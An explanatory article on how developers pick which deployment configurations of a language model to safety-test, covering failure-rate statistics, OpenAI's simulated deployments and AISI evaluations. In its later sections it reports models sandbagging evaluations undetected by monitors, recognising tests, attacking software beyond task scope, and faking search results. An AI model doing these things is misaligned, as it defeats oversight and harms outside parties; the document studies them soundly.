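# Choosing which deployment configurations of an AI model to test for safety

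## What a deployment configuration is and why all of them cannot be tested

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, test them for unsafe behaviour before and after release. Each test runs on the model in one setup, but the businesses that buy access to the model use it in many others. They write their own instructions for it, connect it to their own software, give it documents to consult and sometimes train it further. A deployment configuration is one complete combination of the system prompt, tools, retrieval, memory, context length, scaffold, safeguards and fine-tune used with a base model. Changing any of these can change how often the model does something unsafe, and even a few options for each produce more combinations than a developer can test.

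### The parts of a configuration

An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on the model and sets its configuration, such as an online shop that puts an assistant on its website to handle refunds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes operators from itself and from end users, here the shop's customers.

The shop writes a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It also gives the model tools, which are functions in the shop's software that the model can call. One verifies a customer's identity, one pays a refund and one sends a confirmation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same three in a sample refund test. Retrieval gives the model passages from the shop's returns policy, and memory gives it notes from a customer's earlier conversations. Context length is the amount of text the model processes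 at once, which grows as a conversation goes on.

A language model only produces text, so another program has to call it repeatedly, pass it the tool results and assemble its answers. That program is the scaffold, also called a harness. Safeguards are protections outside the model's own behaviour, such as a classifier that blocks any reply containing another customer's address. A fine-tune is a version of the model trained further on extra data, such as the shop's old chat logs.

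Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, divide such a product into a shell of ordinary software, a layer that composes the prompt, and the model. They argue that many faults arise when data passes between these layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can produce a wrong prompt, which then leads to an abnormal answer. Testing the model alone would miss that fault, which is one reason Anthropic treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and model together.

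Counting configurations and failures requires four more terms. A factor is one thing that can differ between configurations, such as memory, and a level is one of the values it can take, such as on or off. A trial is one run of the model on one test case in one configuration. The failure rate is the probability that a trial in a given configuration, on a stated set of test cases, ends in the unsafe behaviour that the tester is measuring. For the shop, that behaviour might be refunding someone whose identity the assistant never verified.

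It has to be a probability because the same test case can end differently on different runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several trials per test item for this reason. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance warns that outputs vary even at a sampling temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of each word.

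A model's measured safety can depend on its configuration. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through each of three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Averaged over models and benchmarks, two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends each part to the model in a separate call, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some effects on individual models were larger and went in opposite directions. On questions about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

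Part of this comes from the measurement. The splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so the model was often answering an open question instead of the original one. Still, a correction based on Opus would have been in the wrong direction for Llama, and Gringras concludes that safety requires testing in each configuration.

Configurations can also differ without anyone intending it. *AOS-Bench* (2026) compared five agent systems, three with web search and page fetching disabled and two with both available. The paper attributes this difference to configuration rather than to the models, and adds a caveat to every comparison across the systems.

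### Eight factors and 43,200 configurations

Suppose a developer lists eight factors that its operators vary. The list below is invented, but none of the factors is unusual. It holds the safeguards constant and excludes fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Factor | Number of levels | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt type | 6 | none, customer service, coding, tutoring, companionship, document analysis |
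| Tool set | 5 | none, look up records, look up and send messages, look up and make payments, run code |
| Language | 5 | English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi, Arabic |
| Context length | 4 | short, medium, long, very long |
| Scaffold | 4 | single call, tool loop, loop with a critic, several cooperating agents |
| Retrieval source | 3 | none, operator's documents, open web |
| Memory | 3 | none, within a conversation, across conversations |
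| Sampling setting | 2 | low temperature, high temperature |

The number of possible configurations is the product of the numbers of levels: 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 43,200. The shop's assistant uses one of them.

The total depends on how finely the developer divides each factor. The table has three levels of memory, but *Efficient Agents* (2025) compares six memory designs, which differ in what the agent stores and whether it summarises that information. Using six levels would double the total to 86,400. Any additional on/off factor, such as a safeguard that some operators can disable, would double it again.

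System prompts are harder to test exhaustively because they are free text, with no finite list of possible values. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of agent builders, found that human input remains central to how they construct prompts. An operator who chooses whether to include each of twenty optional sentences can produce 1,048,576 different prompts without rewording any sentence. Tool descriptions are also free text, and according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), their wording and the order in which the tools appear influence which tool the model selects.

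Prompts also change over time. Anthropic's *System Prompts* records periodic revisions to the instructions for the company's own Claude apps, but those revisions do not apply to businesses that use the model through its API. The set of possible fine-tunes is just as open-ended, since each new dataset can produce a different model.

A level like "customer service" covers a class of prompts, and a test can use only a few of them. The figure of 43,200 counts combinations of these classes. How well a tested prompt represents the rest of its class depends on how the developer defines the levels.

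### How many trials one configuration needs

Say the shop's assistant goes through *n* trials without a single failure. That does not make its failure rate zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, and the trials are independent draws from the stated test cases, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

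(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials with no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials. One failure in those 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% is weak for a busy product. An assistant that receives 10,000 requests like those in the test each day could fail nearly 100 times a day and stay under the limit. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure in that one configuration.

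The same rule has long been used in medicine, where it is usually called the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, traces its discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use when a clinical trial records no case of a suspected side effect. Researchers can also use the rule to bound the risk for a subgroup, such as one age group or one sex, but *n* must then be the number of patients in that subgroup. Similarly, 300 clean trials of a model with memory off bound its failure rate with memory off.

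Zero recorded failures can also mean that the tester missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing medical studies, tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for adverse events if it reports none. If an automatic grader misses half of the improper refunds, 300 trials with no detected failures put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of detected failures, but 2% on the real rate. The choice of test cases also limits what the trials can show, because 300 polite requests reveal little about how the model handles customers who lie about who they are.

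Running 300 trials in each of the grid's 43,200 configurations would take 12.96 million trials. If a trial takes one minute, that is about 25 years of running time. A developer can run many trials in parallel, but this total covers only one unsafe behaviour in one version of the model. At 30,000 trials per configuration, the total is about 1.3 billion. For comparison, Gringras varied only the scaffold, at four levels, and used up to 10,468 runs per model.

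Even the 13 million trials would not clear all the configurations together with 95% confidence, because the confidence level applies to each configuration separately. If all 43,200 had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about 2,100 of them would show no failures in 300 trials just by chance.

Developers do not claim to test every configuration. In an account of how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), OpenAI says that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and relies on evaluations and observations in more constrained settings as proxies. It says it is still working to cover more deployment harnesses.

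### A reduced example with 32 configurations

Suppose the developer considers only five factors, each either on or off. If these are an operator prompt, tools, retrieval, memory and long context, there are 2⁵ = 32 configurations, from the bare model to the model with everything switched on. Running 300 trials in each configuration takes 9,600 trials in total, which is feasible for many developers, but running 30,000 in each takes 960,000.

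*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested a complete grid of this size. It ran all 32 subsets of five on/off agent components (planning instructions, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. It measured answer quality, not safety, and only tools and memory appear in both lists.

Tool use alone scored higher than all five components together, 0.233 versus 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are averages over ten repetitions with a small Llama model on a question-answering benchmark. Liu calls 32 configurations "a substantial computational commitment" and points out that each further component doubles the computation required.

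A hundred questions per configuration were enough to show large differences in answer quality. They would be much less useful for measuring a rare failure, because 100 trials without a failure only indicate that its rate is below about 3%.

### Which configurations, how many trials, and what to say about the rest

A developer with a limited budget therefore has to decide which configurations to run, how many trials to give each, and what to say about the configurations it leaves out. With a fixed budget of, say, 9,600 trials, testing more configurations means running fewer trials on each.

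In the reduced example, the developer can run 300 trials in each of the 32 configurations and, if nothing fails, bound each failure rate at 1%. It can instead run 600 trials in each of 16 configurations, which halves the bound for those 16 but leaves the others untested. Or it can run all the trials in the configuration that worries it most and bound that failure rate at about 0.03%.

On the full grid, the same 9,600 trials cover at most 22% of the configurations, with one trial each. One trial without a failure is very weak evidence about its configuration, because it leaves open any failure rate up to 95% at the same level of confidence. If the developer draws a configuration at random for every trial and sees no failures, it can still conclude that the average failure rate over all 43,200 configurations is at most about 0.03%. But ten configurations could fail every time without pushing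 the average above that figure, and the 9,600 trials would have about a one in nine chance of missing all ten.

A bound on one configuration's failure rate also can't be extended to similar configurations by calculation alone. Suppose the developer in the reduced example has tested memory without tools and tools without memory, but never both together. Any figure it gives for the combination depends on an assumption, for instance that memory changes the failure rate by the same amount with or without tools. That assumption may well be right, but the developer needs to run some trials with both switched on to find out.

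## Choosing between a usage-weighted average and a worst case

Which configurations a developer should test depends on what it wants to learn. It needs failure rates for the most widely used configurations to predict how many incidents a model will cause, but it may need to test a configuration that almost nobody uses to find out how badly the model can behave.

Suppose three customer-service assistants account for all the use of a model. The look-up assistant reads customer records and handles 95% of requests. The messaging assistant can also send messages and handles 4.9%. The memory assistant does both, keeps notes across conversations, and handles the other 0.1%. The unsafe behaviour, giving one customer's details to someone else, happens in 0.01% of the look-up assistant's requests, 0.1% of the messaging assistant's and 5% of the memory assistant's.

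### Four ways to combine failure rates

Let *w*ᵢ be configuration *i*'s share of use and *p*ᵢ its failure rate. The usage-weighted rate is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

In the example, the usage-weighted average failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.049 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000194, or about 1.9 in 10,000. Out of a million requests, the look-up assistant fails 95 times, the messaging assistant 49 times and the memory assistant 50 times. The memory assistant handles only one request in a thousand but causes about a quarter of the failures.

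The worst-case rate is the highest failure rate in the stated set,

*M* = max *p*ᵢ,

which is 5% here, about 260 times the usage-weighted rate. Usage shares play no part in it.

A tail average lies between the two. The developer ranks the configurations from the highest failure rate to the lowest, takes the worst fraction α of use, and averages over that fraction alone:

*T*(α) = (1/α) Σ *v*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

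where *v*ᵢ is the part of configuration *i*'s share that falls within the worst α. The worst 1% of use consists of everything the memory assistant does (0.1%) and some of what the messaging assistant does (0.9%), so the tail average is (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.009 × 0.001) / 0.01 = 0.59%. For the worst 5% of use it drops to about 0.2%. In finance the same measure goes by the names expected shortfall and conditional value at risk.

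A developer with no usage data can define the worst 1% by counting configurations instead of requests. On the full grid of 43,200, the worst 1% would be the 432 configurations with the highest failure rates, each counted equally. But the result depends on how the developer divides the grid. For instance, dividing memory into six levels instead of three can change the average over the worst 1%, even though the model and its users are the same.

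The fourth measure, expected harm, includes the severity of each failure:

*H* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the average harm done by one failure in configuration *i*. For a privacy leak, a natural unit is the number of people exposed. If a failure exposes one person in the look-up assistant, two in the messaging assistant and twenty in the memory assistant, a million requests expose 95 + 98 + 1,000 = 1,193 people. The memory assistant is now responsible for 84% of the harm.

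Few harms have a convenient unit for adding them up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) grades misbehaviour in coding tasks from 0 to 4, but the scale doesn't specify how many minor incidents equal one severe one. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, an automatic monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, and in 13.62% of tasks (about 7,400) at severity 1 or 2. Even if one severe flag counted as much as a hundred minor ones, the minor ones would still make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. OpenAI avoids choosing weights by reporting the two groups separately.

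### What an average predicts

With a usage-weighted average, the developer can estimate how many incidents to expect. At a million requests a day, the three assistants will leak someone's details about 194 times daily. The developer can plan for that many complaints and check the forecast after release. It can also see which repair would prevent the most failures. Here, that is repairing the look-up assistant, because people use it so much, even though it is the safest of the three.

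The strongest reason to distrust an average is that it can improve while some users become less safe. Suppose a new version of the model halves the look-up assistant's failure rate but raises the memory assistant's from 5% to 8%. Total failures fall from 194 to about 177 per million requests, even though customers of the few businesses that run the memory assistant face a higher risk. Publishing each configuration's failure rate alongside the average would reveal this, provided each configuration had enough trials to show the difference.

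### When the worst case matters

One argument for the worst case is that some failures are so serious that even one is too many. If an agent could destroy a hospital's only copy of its records, the expected number of incidents per year seems irrelevant.

However, the chance of ever seeing the failure depends on use. Over *N* independent requests, the chance of at least one failure is approximately 1 − e^(−*NR*) when the individual rates are small, where *R* is the usage-weighted average failure rate. A configuration that fails 5% of the time but handles ten requests a year has about a 40% chance of failing at least once that year. One that fails once in 100,000 requests but handles a million a year is almost certain to fail. A developer that ranked the two by failure rate would first address the one less likely to fail that year.

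The argument for testing a worst case is better put in terms of how hard rare failures are to measure. If the highest tolerable failure rate is 1 in 10 million, the rule of three requires about 30 million trials drawn from ordinary use, all without a failure. That is rarely practical, so the developer has to look where failures are more likely. Policies that test a single severe configuration rest on this reasoning. OpenAI says that one reason it uses auditor agents, models that search for situations in which another model misbehaves, is that some serious failures are rare.

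A second argument applies when users can choose the configuration. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying on whichever product is most likely to give it. Fifteen independent attempts on the memory assistant have a 54% chance of producing at least one leak, compared with 0.3% at the average rate. OpenAI also scores resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) over repeated attempts. Given a budget of *n* attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The same system card includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, which estimated that 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

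No attacker can choose among all 43,200 configurations. A customer of the online shop cannot give its assistant new tools. An attacker who signs up as an operator can write the system prompt and attach tools, but cannot remove safeguards the developer controls. The maximum should therefore cover only the configurations that a given person can reach. If a developer takes the maximum over the whole grid, it may spend its effort on a configuration that no attacker could obtain.

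Usage can also shift after the tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model trained for long-running tasks. New kinds of failure appeared that existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. An average based on earlier use would have given little warning of these failures. The worst-case rate stays valid however usage shifts among the tested configurations, but only because it assumes that all use moves to the least safe one. A developer that expects the memory assistant to grow from 0.1% to 2% of use learns little from a figure that assumes 100%.

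Whichever argument a developer accepts, the developer also has to allow for the highest measured rate usually being too high. Suppose that all 32 configurations in the reduced example have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, and each is tested with 300 trials. There is about a two in three chance that at least one of them shows seven or more failures, a measured rate of 2.3% or higher. Running fresh trials in the configuration with the highest measured rate would correct this, because the new results would not have been selected for being high.

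### OpenAI's simulated deployments

A developer can estimate the usage-weighted failure rate, *R*, without listing any configurations. It can draw requests at random from real traffic and run each one in the configuration it came from. Each configuration then appears in the sample about as often as it does in use, so the sample's unweighted failure rate estimates *R*.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They picked user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model checked them for 20 known kinds, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. After release, the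 researchers ran the same grading model on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the simulation. They simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns had not meaningfully improved the estimates in preliminary experiments.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results, but they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so not all of the forecasting took place before deployment. The analyses of the earlier releases were retrospective.

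They compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses the set in its system cards, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. In 13 of the comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, for which it had recorded a failure rate of zero for every model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

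This supports sampling by usage when the aim is to forecast what will happen in use. A set of deliberately hard prompts consists mostly of requests that are rare in practice, so a model can improve on them without improving on more common requests.

A much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one did, was harder to beat. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better. Many rates had hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates were often excellent forecasts. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation did better on eight of those. That is useful to a developer mainly worried about unpleasant surprises, but the developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

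OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better forecast.

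To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap between simulated and real results, apart from sampling noise, must come from the simulated environment. They call this environment error. Prefix error is the gap between GPT-5.4's results on its own prefixes and on GPT-5.2's, and it comes from changes in what people ask. Most of the error in the largest misses was environment error. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

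Testing in an inaccurate environment amounts to testing a slightly different deployment configuration. The researchers suspect their main problem was a sampling pipeline that differed from the production one, and they say they have since fixed it. A developer that chooses its list of configurations carefully could still make the same mistake if its test versions differ from what operators run.

The exclusions from the main analysis matter more for choosing configurations. The analysis leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, all API traffic, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and conversations with file attachments. Operators build their products through the API, so the study averages over the configurations of OpenAI's consumer chat product and omits the traffic in which configurations vary most. The online shop could not use a low rate in the study's results to estimate how often its refund assistant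 will fail.

An operator can run its own simulation, as Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) did in *Screen Before You Serve* for a card-delivery assistant at Nubank, a digital bank. Synthetic customers talked to each version of the assistant, and a simulator answered its tool calls, so no test touched a real account. For four deployed versions, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and found that the average evaluation scores were highly correlated across versions. Four versions are few for a correlation, and most of the five checks measured service quality rather than safety. The paper's advice to keep runs that follow the real mix of requests separate from targeted probes is useful for anyone who wants both an average and a search for bad cases.

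OpenAI now uses its own method when it launches models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

### Agentic tasks with simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but an agent may call hundreds of tools whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tool responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

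When this simulator had little information, a judging model that saw one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what the judge would get by guessing.

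The comparison in the GPT-6 Astra system card uses the same approach. On the same internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time, fooling the judge 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, part of its advantage may not carry over to real use. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains Astra's advantage, but doesn't rule it out.

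These tasks cover tools much better than the chat study does, but they hardly vary the rest of the configuration. All of them ran in the Codex scaffold with the model's standard system prompt, on work by OpenAI staff. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions could be stronger when the system prompt stressed persistence, so the internal rate may not apply to an operator whose prompt tells the agent never to give up.

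### Recalculating the average when usage changes

A developer that knows the failure rate of each configuration can update the average without running new trials. It replaces the old shares *w*ᵢ with the new shares *w*ᵢ′:

*R*′ = Σ *w*ᵢ′*p*ᵢ.

If the memory assistant's share of use grows from 0.1% to 2% and the look-up assistant's shrinks to 93.1%, the average rises from 1.9 to 11.4 failures per 10,000 requests, even though the assistants have not changed.

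The GPT-6 Astra system card contains real rates that allow the same calculation. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes, using instructions that either included or omitted a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 8.0% of tasks with the policy and 18.8% without it, compared with 3.0% and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. If a fifth of operators' tasks ran without the policy, Sol's average on this test would rise from 8.0% to about 10.2%, and Astra's from 3.0% to 3.1%. A developer would therefore have much more reason to find out how many operators drop the policy when releasing Sol than when releasing Astra.

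Reweighting assumes that each configuration's failure rate stays the same as its share changes. The rate may change, because businesses that adopt the memory assistant next year may use it for different work than current users do. Requests also change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of that. They suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

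The result also depends on how many trials each configuration received. If the developer spreads 9,600 trials in proportion to current use, the memory assistant gets about ten, and there is a 60% chance that none of them fails. With no failures, the recalculated average for the whole product is about 1.4 in 10,000. A single failure would raise the memory assistant's measured rate to 10% and the average to about 21 in 10,000.

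To avoid this, the developer can test rare configurations more heavily than their use would justify and reduce their weight afterwards. For a fixed number of trials, sampling error in *R* is smallest when the trials are allocated in proportion to *w*ᵢ√(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)), so the developer needs a rough guess at the rates beforehand. In the example, this gives the memory assistant about 186 of the 9,600 trials, nearly 20 times its share of use. Williams and colleagues propose a similar method for future simulations, sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then adjusting for the bias.

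No adjustment can make up for a configuration having no trials. Its term in the sum is *w*ᵢ′*p*ᵢ, and without trials *p*ᵢ could be anything from 0 to 1. If the developer had never tested the memory assistant and its share grew to 2%, the average could lie between 1.4 and about 201 failures per 10,000 requests, even if the other two rates were known exactly. Only trials in that configuration, or an assumption about how much it resembles the tested ones, can narrow that range.

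## Testing one worst-case configuration to stand for the rest

If a developer knew which configuration of its model was the most dangerous, it might be able to test that one and skip the others. Call this configuration *W*. The reasoning has two premises:

1. *W* is at least as dangerous as every configuration that operators and users can reach.
2. *W* is acceptably safe.

If the worst-case configuration *W* is acceptably safe, and no other permitted configuration is less safe than *W*, then every permitted configuration is acceptably safe. In terms of failure rates, if every permitted configuration *c* has a failure rate *p*(*c*) ≤ *p*(*W*), and *p*(*W*) is below the highest rate the developer will tolerate, then every *p*(*c*) is also below that rate.

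Testing only the worst configuration would take far fewer trials. Running 300 trials in each of the grid's 43,200 configurations takes almost 13 million. If the developer knows that *W* is the worst, 300 trials in *W* without a failure are enough to put the failure rate of every configuration below 1% with 95% confidence, and 9,600 are enough to put it below about 0.03%. The 95% confidence holds for all the configurations at once, because the developer has estimated only one rate.

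The developer can allow for the possibility that some configurations fail more often than *W*. If it is sure that none fails more than *k* times as often, then *n* clean trials in *W* bound every configuration's failure rate at about 3*k*/*n*. With *k* = 5, the 9,600 trials give a bound of 0.16%. But without trials in other configurations, any value of *k* is largely a guess.

The argument also helps only if *W* turns out to be safe. If *W* is unsafe, the developer still doesn't know whether the other 43,199 configurations are unsafe too.

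### Dangerous capabilities

The first premise is most plausible for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. For these, the tester wants to know what a determined person could get out of the model. To build *W*, the tester uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, switches off the safeguards, and adds tools and computing time. Anyone with this setup can do whatever a person with a weaker one can, because they can leave the extra tools unused. If capability means the best result any method can get from a configuration, adding methods can't lower it.

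A test, however, records what the model did in particular runs, which may be well below the best it can do. In Liu's experiment, an agent with all five components switched on scored lower than one with tools alone, so a tester who switches everything on may underestimate the model. Finding the setup that gets the best performance from a model is a separate task, which testers call elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limits on agents' computing changed both their measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

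AISI's hardest hacking test shows that a supposed worst case can fall short of the most a model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which models with their safeguards disabled had to gain control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. It also expects the models' real capabilities to exceed what it measured, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

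That caveat matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero with the scaffold and budget that AISI gave it. An attacker with better ones might succeed. But the network was in some ways an easier target than a real one, because it had no security team responding to attacks and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. So the test could understate what the models can do and still overstate their chances against a well-defended company.

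A model might also perform badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. The tests pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does this unasked. But the finding makes a low score in *W* weaker evidence of low capability.

The premise also depends on knowing which configurations people can reach. If customers can fine-tune the model, they may produce a version that is less safe than any the developer has tried. Each new tool an operator connects can also add configurations that *W* was never meant to cover.

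### Behaviours without a common worst case

A model's propensities are what it tends to do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. The setup that is worst for hacking may be ordinary or even unusually safe with respect to these propensities.

The shop's refund assistant may guess whether a customer is owed a refund if it can't access the order records. Giving it access makes this error less likely because it can check, so a configuration with every tool switched on would be a poor stand-in for one with none.

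Switching off safeguards makes a model more likely to give harmful help but less likely to over-refuse, meaning to turn down harmless requests. If the shop has a classifier that blocks replies containing another customer's address, it may sometimes block a customer's own address by mistake. That mistake can't happen in a test with the safeguards off. A version of the model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on over-refusal, but the developer would learn nothing about over-refusal in the product. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately in its GPT-6 Astra system card.

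It may be impossible to pick the worst configuration for sycophancy in advance. AISI found that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, and Gringras found that the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less.

| Behaviour | Likely effect of removing safeguards and adding tools | Plausible worst configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with a cyberattack | Increases it | No refusals or safeguards, many tools, large computing budget |
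| Refusing harmless requests | Reduces it | Strict system prompt, every safeguard on |
| Errors from missing information | Often reduces them | No tools or retrieval |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | Unclear | Unknown before testing |
| Exceeding instructions | More opportunities, unclear effect on willingness | Unknown before testing |

OpenAI distinguishes two risks from models with Astra's hacking ability: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. A version trained not to refuse is a sensible worst case for malicious use. It is less suitable for the second risk, because that training may also change how the model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful.

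To test propensities, evaluators often vary the situation instead of looking for one extreme. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests that vary the motivation for the research, the type of activity, the threat of replacement and the model's autonomy. The paper still lists scenario coverage as a limitation, since a model that behaves well in all of these scenarios might misbehave in another.

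### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test that measured a propensity in the kind of configuration used to test capabilities. AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a simulated security-testing task, with the classifiers that block hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model attacked software outside the scope of its task. It completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

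The 29.2% is not the rate at which the public product does this. That rate depends on at least three things, which can be multiplied together:

public rate = *q* × *a* × *m*.

Here *q* is the share of real tasks that put the model in a similar situation, *a* is the chance that it then carries out an attack if nothing stops it, and *m* is the chance that the safeguards miss the attack. AISI's figure is an estimate of *a* for one set of scenarios. Suppose one task in 100,000 is similar and the safeguards miss 1% of attacks. The public rate would then be about 3 in 100 million tasks. If the safeguards missed half of attacks, it would be about 150 in 100 million. The values of *q* and *m* in this example are invented, because AISI's test measured neither.

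Even *a* could be different in a product. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, whereas a person might have said no. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. AISI's 29.2% isn't an upper bound either, because an operator whose system prompt urges the agent to finish at any cost might see a higher rate.

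The result does show that training alone doesn't reliably keep Astra within its instructions. According to Help Net Security, AISI also tried a version of the task that explicitly limited the model to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet. The public product therefore depends on its outer safeguards to prevent such attacks. OpenAI's classifiers are meant to block them, and the company also monitors all external use where Astra calls tools. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may be needed as well, but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

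Like the rates, the ranking of models under *W* may not carry over to other deployments. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test but received fewer serious flags in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, even within that simulation, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. The two tests used different tasks and counted different behaviours, so the configuration may not explain the reversal. Still, a developer that used either test to represent every deployment would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model did better in the other.

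### When the worst case is unacceptable

For the most capable models, the second premise can fail outright. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets this threshold.

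No developer would call such a model acceptable for general release without safeguards, so the bounding argument can't be used to justify releasing the public product. The case for release depends on the safeguards, and the developer has to show that they work in the configurations people will use. A classifier that catches an attack written in English in a short chat may be less reliable in Hindi or near the end of a very long session. The developer therefore still has to choose which configurations to test, now to find where the safeguards are weakest.

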